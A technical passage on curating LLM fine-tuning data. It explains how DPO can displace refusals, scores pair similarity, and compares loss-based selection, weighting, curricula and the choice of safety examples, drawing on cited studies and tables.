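Training with DPO reduced the loss, but it also lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rate fell similarly on held-out requests. Training the model to prefer one refusal to another made both less likely and compliant answers more likely. A developer who tracked only the loss and the margin would have concluded that the run succeeded.

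Displacement is usually less serious in general chat training, where models often improve despite it, but it is still an active research problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) studies changes to the loss that would prevent it. A simpler remedy is to add the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, this largely stopped preferred responses from becoming less likely.

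### The similarity score

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The model reads each response, and the method adds up the hidden embeddings from which it predicts the tokens. If P is the sum for the preferred response and R the sum for the rejected one, the score is:

CHES = P·R − P·P

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and training on the pair should lower the preferred response's probability more. If P is (3, 1), then P·P is 10. A rejected response with R = (4, 1) gives a score of 13 − 10 = 3, and one with R = (−1, 2) gives −1 − 10 = −11. Scoring a dataset takes one forward pass over it and no gradients.

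To test the score, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, medium or high scores. The log-probability of the preferred responses rose in the lowest-scoring groups and fell in the others, with larger drops at higher scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict these changes.

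The raw score depends partly on length, because most products of hidden embeddings are positive and a long rejected response therefore tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues used a length-adjusted version to filter the refusal data. It gave high scores mainly to pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. Training on either kind of pair alone reduced refusals.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the decline and made the models refuse more often than before training. Adding the supervised loss also prevented the decline but increased refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more remained. A developer could first try a simpler rule, keeping only pairs that consist of one refusal and one compliant answer. Training on human-labeled responses from a variety of models also avoided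 displacement, so a developer could instead collect more distinct responses rather than discard most of the data.

Pang and colleagues attribute the harm from pairs with nearly equal ratings to displacement. Displacement could also explain some of the harm from pairs with a high validation loss, but these need not be the same pairs. Computing both the rating gap and the validation loss for one dataset, then removing the pairs that only one measure flags, would show which is responsible.

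### Comparing categories of pairs

A loss cutoff that suits one category may be wrong for another, partly because the margin sums log-probability changes over all tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each preferred token by 0.05 and leaves the rejected response unchanged. With β at 0.1, the margin is 2.0 for a 400-token answer and 0.1 for a 20-token refusal. The losses are 0.13 and 0.64, so the refusal looks much harder even though the change per token is the same. A single cutoff for the whole mixture could then remove most of the short refusals. Ranking pairs within a category, among responses of similar length, avoids this.

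Categories also differ in how much the two responses in a pair differ. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a set of coding pairs in which the responses often differ only in whether the code has comments. *ξ-DPO* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose margin already exceeds a cutoff. In its experiments, the best percentile for the cutoff differed between datasets, and the same percentile could correspond to quite different margins. The coding pairs may need a different cutoff from pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer.

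Some developers already filter safety data separately. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping an ordinary pair only if a judge scored the better response above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the other. For safety pairs, scored from 1 to 5, the better response needed a score above 3 and a gap of at least 1. These rules use the judge's scores rather than the loss, so they do not check whether the two responses are too similar for the model to distinguish.

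### What to log for each pair

For each pair, a developer should store the category, both responses' token counts and their log-probabilities under the reference model. At every checkpoint, the developer should also record both log-probabilities under the current model, the margin and the DPO loss. Scoring held-out pairs from each category the same way shows whether the changes during training carry over to pairs the model has not seen.

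The log-probabilities are the most important entries, because the margin and the loss can be calculated from them but they can't be recovered from the margin or the loss. They also make runs with different values of β comparable. If the log-probability of the preferred response has risen by 20 more than that of the rejected response, the loss is 0.13 when β is 0.1 but 0.60 when β is 0.01.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | DPO loss | Likely meaning | What to do |
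|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely | Less likely | Falling | Training works as intended | Continue |
| Less likely | Much less likely | Falling | Likelihood displacement | Sample new responses and check the similarity score |
| Much more likely | More likely | Falling | The model is learning features the responses share | Check that it is not learning the faults of the rejected response |
| Little change | Little change | Near 0.69 | The model is not learning the pair | Check the label and whether the responses differ enough |
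| Less likely | More likely | Rising | Other pairs may contradict this one, or the label may be wrong | Read the pair and similar ones |

Displacement can begin late in a run. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the likelihood of the preferred response rose at first under ordinary DPO but fell markedly after step 1,000, so a single measurement early in training would have missed the decline.

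The developer also cannot tell from the log-probabilities of the two stored responses which other responses have become more likely. Whenever the preferred responses in the refusal category become less likely, the developer therefore needs to sample new answers to harmful requests, even if the loss is still falling.

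## How to select, weight or order data by loss

Selecting fine-tuning examples by loss sometimes works better than random selection, but the gain is usually small and depends on the task, the amount of data kept and the exact score used. Keeping only the highest-loss examples is risky when few are kept, because they represent too little of the dataset. Giving high-loss examples more weight favors errors as much as rare valid examples. Putting easy examples before hard ones rarely helps if the total amount of training stays the same. For refusals, researchers have had more success selecting examples by topic and by what the model currently gets wrong, but they have not compared these methods with selection by loss.

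### Scores that disagree

Ranking examples by perplexity is the same as ranking them by per-example loss. A developer can keep the examples with the lowest perplexity, which are usually clean but may teach little, or those with the highest, which contain more that is new to the model but also more errors. Keeping the examples closest to the median is a compromise.

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) measures how little the prompt helps the model predict the response. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, define it as:

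IFD = perplexity of the response given the prompt / perplexity of the response alone

Developers who use IFD keep the examples with high scores. A score above 1 means that the prompt makes the response harder to predict, which may mean that the response does not match the prompt.

One can also rank examples by how far their loss falls during a short fine-tuning run. This drop is the negative of the excess loss relative to the base model. Loss-trajectory clustering records each example's loss at more checkpoints, groups examples with similar loss curves and draws equally from the groups, on the theory that training on examples with similar curves has similar effects.

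Six invented examples show how much these scores can disagree.

| Example | Loss given the prompt | Loss without the prompt | Loss after short fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stock refusal | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| B: short sum | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| C: poem | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| D: refusal of a rare request | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| E: answer attached to the wrong prompt | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| F: obscure fact | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

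The next table ranks the examples in the order each method would pick them, starting from 1. The last column groups them by their losses before and after fine-tuning.

| Example | Low perplexity | Middle perplexity | High perplexity | High IFD | Largest fall in loss | Trajectory group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | I |
| B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | I |
| C | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | II |
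| D | 3 | 1 (tie) | 4 | 4 | 2 | I |
| E | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | III |
| F | 4 | 1 (tie) | 3 | 6 | 3 | II |

Selecting by high perplexity or by IFD picks the faulty example first. Clustering also always picks it if it takes one example from each group, because the faulty example is alone in its group. Selecting by the largest fall in loss avoids the faulty example but ranks the stock refusal above the refusal of a rare request, even though the rare one may be more useful for training.

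### Difficulty against coverage

The most thorough recent test of difficulty scores found little advantage over random choice. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They kept between 1% and 75% of the data and compared random samples with the examples that five scores ranked as hardest:

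- **Perplexity:** high perplexity of the response.
- **Confidence:** low probability of the response, averaged over epochs.
- **Variability:** large changes in that probability between epochs.
- **Variance of gradients:** large changes during training in how strongly the response's logits depend on the words of the prompt.
- **Usable information:** little benefit from the prompt, measured by comparing a model trained with the prompts to one trained without them.

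Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best. Variance of gradients had the highest average accuracy of the five scores, but variability did better on one dataset. Most methods needed half the data or less to come close to the accuracy of training on all of it, so these datasets contained a lot of redundant data.

Pandia and colleagues suspected that the hardest examples cover too little of the dataset. To measure coverage, they clustered the model's internal representations of all the examples and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how the full dataset and the selected subset were spread over the clusters. The divergence ranges from 0, when the two distributions are the same, to 0.69. If a dataset is half chat and half mathematics and the selected subset is 90% mathematics, the divergence is about 0.10.

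Random samples always had the lowest divergence. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so poorer coverage tended to go with lower accuracy. However, each correlation pools all the methods and budgets. A 1% subset will tend to have poorer coverage than a 75% subset and to produce a less accurate model, so the amount of data may explain part of the relation. Computing the correlation separately at each budget would remove this effect. Pandia and colleagues state that they have not shown that poorer coverage causes the lower accuracy.

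Their better evidence comes from selecting for coverage directly. They divided the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and took one random example from each. On the multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random sampling. They then tried it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which mixes many kinds of task. The table shows OLMo 2 7B's scores on general knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (BBH) and coding (HumanEval).

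| Selection | MMLU, 1% | MMLU, 25% | BBH, 1% | BBH, 25% | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High perplexity | 61.6 | 61.7 | 11.5 | 48.3 | 6.5 | 31.4 |
| Low confidence | 61.7 | 62.1 | 45.2 | 48.0 | 15.7 | 29.5 |
| High variability | 61.6 | 61.9 | 7.5 | 47.9 | 14.9 | 30.6 |
| Variance of gradients | 61.0 | 61.2 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
| Random | 60.9 | 61.7 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
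| Coverage | 61.6 | 62.6 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 40.2 |
| All data | 62.2 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

Models trained on the 1% of examples with the highest perplexity (500 examples) almost completely failed at reasoning and coding. MMLU scores hardly differ, so they are of little use for comparing selection methods. Coverage's lead over random sampling in coding is uncertain, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and random sampling scored higher at 5% of the data (36.5 against 31.8).

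Pandia and colleagues also tried taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead of a random one. This did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it at small budgets, so selecting for difficulty seems to add little once a subset has good coverage.

Selecting examples of middle perplexity gave a similar result on a much larger dataset. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, compared ways of choosing 3.5% of 2 million examples to train a 16-billion-parameter model. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model scored 81.9 when trained on examples of middle perplexity, 82.6 on a random sample and 83.3 on all the data. The best method reached 84.0, but it chose training examples whose internal representations resembled those of the test questions, so it used information about the test tasks that random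 sampling did not.

### Where selection by loss wins

Selecting data by loss has worked most clearly in mathematics. *PPL-Factory* (Zhang and Gross, 2026) computes the loss separately on the reasoning and the final answer, puts both on the same scale and gives the answer half as much weight. At small budgets, it samples at random from examples around the middle of the combined loss, usually from a band twice as large as the number needed. In tests with three Llama models on school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), keeping 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, the method beat random sampling in 17 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 1.4 points.

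Simpler rules based on the perplexity of the whole text usually did worse than random sampling. Selecting the examples closest to the median did worse in 13 of the 18 comparisons, and selecting those with the highest perplexity did worse in 12. Drawing at random from a wider band probably helps because it improves coverage. In a separate test on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter model, the method beat random sampling by about 5 points when selecting 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. With 1%, or about 75 problems, the model scored 62.9% with the method and 58.1% with a random sample. Some of the figures for 10% of GSM8K differ between two tables in the paper, by 3 points for the method, so small differences are not very reliable.

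The best perplexity band can also depend on the domain. In *InstructDiff*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with 10,000 examples in each of four domains and kept 20% for code and 10% for each of the others. The table shows average benchmark scores, which are comparable only within a column.

| Selection | Mathematics | General instructions | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.8 | 3.8 | 46.8 | 40.8 |
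| Low perplexity | 27.0 | 5.7 | 49.8 | 40.3 |
| Middle perplexity | 25.7 | 4.9 | 42.4 | 41.3 |
| High perplexity | 22.8 | 5.6 | 50.5 | 39.7 |
| IFD | 22.0 | 6.5 | 44.6 | 37.1 |
| InstructDiff | 31.6 | 7.5 | 56.4 | 45.1 |
| All data | 27.1 | 4.9 | 53.1 | 43.0 |

IFD was better than random sampling for general instructions but worse in the other three domains. The high-perplexity band was the best of the three in medicine and the worst in mathematics and code.

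Su and colleagues' method, InstructDiff, first fine-tunes a copy of the model on 1,000 random examples. It then computes how much this changed the loss on every example and discards the 10% whose loss fell most and the 10% whose loss fell least or rose most. From the rest, it keeps the examples on which the entropy of the model's predictions fell least or rose most. Leaving out the loss filter lowered the results in all four domains, by between 1.7 and 5.6 points, so the change in loss was useful for removing extremes even though the final selection was based on entropy. In medicine, keeping the examples with the highest entropy scored slightly higher (57.0) than InstructDiff, although the paper describes InstructDiff as the best method in every domain.

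In *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine difficulty with loss-trajectory clustering. They add random noise to the model's weights, measure the loss on the first 100 tokens of each reasoning text and discard the easier group. They then cluster the remaining texts by the loss on their first 1,000 tokens at several altered versions of the model. From each cluster, they take the texts whose loss rises most between the first and last versions. Trained on 1,000 medical examples selected this way, Qwen2.5-7B reached an average accuracy of 57.7%. Removing the parts of the method one after another lowered this to 54.1%, and the largest drops came from the last two steps.

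S2L, an earlier clustering method, was second best on Llama in this comparison but barely better than random on Qwen. Jin and colleagues also prove that examples with similar losses at the altered versions have similar gradients along the direction of fine-tuning. The guarantee is loose, because even when the losses are identical, the bound is about 0.7 times the largest possible gradient norm.

### Why the results differ

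The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Han and Huang found that models trained on the 10% of examples with the highest IFD gave better answers than models trained on everything. In pairwise judgments, their wins exceeded their losses by 19% to 29% of the prompts. But Han and Huang did not test a random 10%, and a smaller dataset may improve chat answers however it is chosen. Benchmark results were mixed. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on the Alpaca-GPT4 instructions, selecting by IFD raised the GSM8K score from 47.5 to 53.4 but lowered the BBH score from 40.9 to 35.5.

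Difficulty scores should also work better on a pool that has already been cleaned, although none of these studies tested the same score before and after cleaning. In the medical data that Jin and colleagues used, earlier curators had removed reasoning that led to wrong answers. They had also removed questions that either of two Qwen models could answer, and Jin and colleagues later fine-tuned one of those models. A high loss was therefore less likely to mean an error than in an unchecked mixture.

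Selection also helps less when the pool is larger. InstructDiff's lead over random sampling in mathematics was 5.8 points when it chose 1,000 of 10,000 examples, but only 1.9 points when it chose 10,000 of 100,000. The lead for general instructions shrank from 3.7 to 0.8 points. A random sample of 10,000 already covers most kinds of example, so careful selection may have fewer gaps to fill.

An example's score is specific to the model used to compute it. When Su and colleagues used several models to select examples from the same pool, the selections from two Qwen models overlapped by more than 60%, but those from Qwen and Llama models overlapped by only 15% to 20%. A developer who reuses a published selection made with a different model family may lose most of its benefit.

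### Weighting categories

Weighting keeps every example but changes how much each one counts. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) reduces the loss of the worst category instead of the average. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the objective as:

minimize over the model's parameters: the maximum over q of (q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + q_B L_B)

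Here L is the mean loss of a category, and the weights q are at least zero and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the category with the highest loss. In practice, training programs shift the weights gradually. *RoME* (2025), which applies the method to optimization problems, makes each weight proportional to exp(η × L), where η controls how strongly the weights respond to the loss. If refusals have a loss of 1.2, chat 0.9 and code 0.5, an η of 2 gives them weights of 56%, 31% and 14%.

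The category with the highest loss may just be the hardest to predict, so weighting by loss could shift most of the weight from refusals to a collection of poems. Replacing L with excess loss relative to a well-trained reference model would reduce this problem.

*STaR-DRO* (2026) points out that many groups have few or no examples in a given batch, which makes their estimated losses noisy and can make the weights swing erratically. CoCoNot, the safety dataset that makes up half a percent of the mixture described in the first section, would be absent from about half of all batches of 128 examples. Computing category losses in separate scoring passes, and updating the weights only after each pass, would give steadier estimates. *STaR-DRO* also notes that raising the weight of hard groups lowers the weight of easy ones. Low-loss refusals could therefore lose weight while training on other data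 is weakening them.

Reweighting can still help when the categories are all reasonably large. In Koh and colleagues' comparison, the reweighting method CoBa raised average accuracy by 1.2 points over standard training.

### Weighting single examples

Up-weighting gives each example a weight that grows with its loss, whereas truncation ignores the highest losses. Suppose a category has 100 refusals, and 98 of them have a loss of 0.5. The other two each have a loss of 5, one because its response is wrong and the other because it correctly refuses a rare kind of request. The table shows how much each example counts compared with ordinary training.

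| Method | Ordinary refusal | Wrong response | Rare valid refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight proportional to loss | 0.85 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Highest 2% left out | 1.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Group DRO that doubles the category's weight | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The wrong response and the rare refusal have the same loss, so every method treats them alike. Up-weighting teaches the model the error along with the rare refusal, and truncation discards both. Group DRO weights whole categories, but the two outliers raise this category's mean loss from 0.50 to 0.59, which increases the weight of every example in it.

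*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that outliers tend to dominate the worst-case loss, and describes an earlier method, DORO, that discards a fraction of the highest losses before computing it. This protects the model from errors but also excludes rare valid examples. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated weights can make training unstable or overemphasize a narrow signal.

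For a small alignment category, reading the highest-loss examples is safer than either kind of weighting. The developer can correct wrong responses and write several variations of rare refusals, which gives the rare cases more weight without repeating the same text.

### Easy-to-hard ordering

A curriculum presents examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. A fair test changes only the order. For example, *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) compares easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order while keeping the examples, the amount of training and the optimizer the same. Without these controls, a curriculum may seem to help only because it repeats some examples more often or involves more training.

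*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared easy-to-hard order with random order in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using artificial deduction problems whose difficulty could be set exactly and the same training budget for every run. Easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage across several datasets and model families. A curriculum should be most likely to help on problems like these, because the hard ones consist of the same steps as the easy ones.

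The main positive result in supervised fine-tuning depends on how the study measured difficulty. *LLM Complexity* (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, sampling examples with probability proportional to exp(−difficulty/τ) and raising τ during training. An example of difficulty 1 is 7.4 times as likely to appear as one of difficulty 3 when τ is 1, but only 1.6 times as likely when τ is 4. Of four difficulty measures, the paper's own led to the highest average accuracy, above random sampling. This sampling changes how often each example appears as well as when, so the gain may come partly from selection. Each method had only three runs, and the scores from random sampling varied by up to 2.6 points.

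Order may matter more for stability than for the best result. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trained a model in five stages to write neural network code. A single run with the stages in random order gave about the same or a better peak score at most stages, but one epoch produced no working network in 15 attempts, which never happened with the planned order. In pretraining, *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) found noisier gradients with random order in models of up to 70 million parameters. The differences in stability were smaller in larger models, so they may matter little at the sizes developers normally fine-tune.

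There is a better reason to consider difficulty in reinforcement learning, because methods such as GRPO compare several attempts at the same problem, and the model learns nothing if all of them succeed or all fail. *AdaCuRL* (2025) matches problems to the model's current ability and reports higher rewards and test scores than with shuffled data. It also revisits old problems and changes the reference model during training, so order alone may not explain the improvement. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared orders more directly and found that easy-to-hard order improved results on hard problems and hard-to-easy order improved results on easy ones, but neither matched random mixing overall.

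In those experiments, the model did better on the kind of problem it had seen last. Replaying 20% of earlier data helped mainly on the earlier or easier problems. This suggests that in a fine-tuning mixture, the order of categories could matter more than the order of difficulty. If a curriculum puts refusals first because their loss is low, the model may forget them while it trains on harder code and mathematics. Random mixing avoids this risk. Results from preference training don't favor a curriculum either, since Selective DPO worked about as well with its pairs in random order.

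### Choosing safety examples

Research on safety data supports the case for coverage. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added 50 to 1,000 safety examples. They compared four kinds of example, defined by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. Refusals of harmful requests worked best. They then chose equal numbers of these refusals from each category of harm. The table shows attack success rates.

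| Safety examples added | Random | Balanced by topic | Refusals only, balanced by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

The number of examples had a much larger effect than the method of choosing them. Balancing by topic and behavior helped most at around 100 to 150 examples. At 500, random sampling worked nearly as well, probably because a random sample of that size contains most topics. Adding too many safety examples made the model refuse more harmless requests.

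Examples that correct the model's current mistakes seem more useful than examples of what it already does. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided harmful requests into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal, so the wording could not affect the comparison. In three models, training on the requests the model had answered unsafely resulted in lower attack success rates than training on those it had refused.

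The DataRx method turns this into a continuous score. It uses the model's internal states to measure how strongly a training response expresses refusal, subtracts the same measure for the model's own answer, and keeps the refusals with the largest difference. The table shows average attack success rates after fine-tuning on seven ordinary tasks with 1% of safety examples added from either of two public datasets.

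| Safety examples | Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | Llama 3 8B, Aegis | Qwen2.5 7B, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5 7B, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Random | 59.2% | 7.5% | 50.1% | 13.8% |
| Longest responses | 50.2% | 53.7% | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| Refusals balanced by topic | 27.9% | 6.0% | 22.7% | 5.7% |
| DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Training on random examples from BeaverTails made the models much less safe than using no safety data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples in the dataset. Most of the improvement over random selection came from choosing only refusals and balancing the topics. For Llama with BeaverTails, this lowered the rate by 31 points, and DataRx lowered it by a further 14. Selecting the longest responses did harm even with Aegis, where random examples helped, possibly because long responses are less often refusals. Safer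 models generally refused more harmless requests, as Pham and colleagues also found.

A small, well-chosen set may also be enough for models that reason before answering. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that some of these models identify a harmful request while reasoning, but their internal signal for refusal drops just before they answer. They trained a small classifier to measure this signal and selected the 700 examples, out of 40,000, with the largest drop. After training on these 700, an 8-billion-parameter model's attack success rate on one test fell from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% after training on all 40,000. The smaller set also preserved slightly more of the model's general ability. But the comparison did not include a random set of 700, and the results of Pham and colleagues suggest that a random set might do nearly as well.

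None of these studies selected safety examples by loss. However, a model that answers a harmful request unsafely must assign a fairly low probability to the start of a refusal, so high loss on the first few tokens could identify the most useful refusals with little compute. Researchers could test this by choosing the same number of refusals by first-token loss, by whole-response loss, by the DataRx score and at random within each topic. All four sets should use the same standard refusal, because otherwise first-token loss would partly measure unusual wording.

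### Choosing at three budgets

A fair comparison has to include the compute used for scoring. Training on the full dataset for two epochs takes about as much compute as six scoring passes. Scoring everything and training on the best 10% takes 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 passes, about the same as training on a random 27% without scoring. In the Tülu 3 experiment, 10% chosen for coverage beat a random 25% on MMLU (62.7 against 61.7) and BBH (49.6 against 48.2), but not on HumanEval (34.9 against 37.5). Scores that require training on the full dataset first, such as variability, save no compute unless the developer reuses the selection for several runs. Perplexity takes no extra compute if the developer has already recorded baseline losses.

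When selecting a small subset, up to about 5% of the data, the developer should first make sure it covers the range of examples. The developer can cluster the general data and take one random example from each cluster, but should choose the alignment data separately. A uniform 5% sample of the 2.1-million-example mixture would contain about 550 CoCoNot examples and only three or four from the set of 69. Keeping all 10,957 CoCoNot examples would make them about a tenth of the subset, which might cause too many refusals. A reasonable starting point is to include the whole set of 69 and about 1,000 refusals balanced by topic, with priority for requests the model currently answers unsafely.

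At a medium budget, roughly 10% to 50% of the data, a random sample from each category is a strong default. Selection by loss is most worth trying for mathematics with verified answers, where the developer can sample randomly from a wide middle band of loss. For other general data, the developer can test whether removing examples with extreme excess loss helps. This test should include several random samples of the same size as the filtered set, because a single sample may be unusually good or bad. In alignment categories, the developer should read the examples at the extremes before removing any.

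With the full budget, the developer doesn't need to select data by loss, and random order is the best default. The recorded losses are still useful for finding errors and deciding when to stop training on a category. If a category needs more weight, the developer can try two or three fixed shares and compare the resulting models on behavioral tests, including how often they refuse harmless requests.
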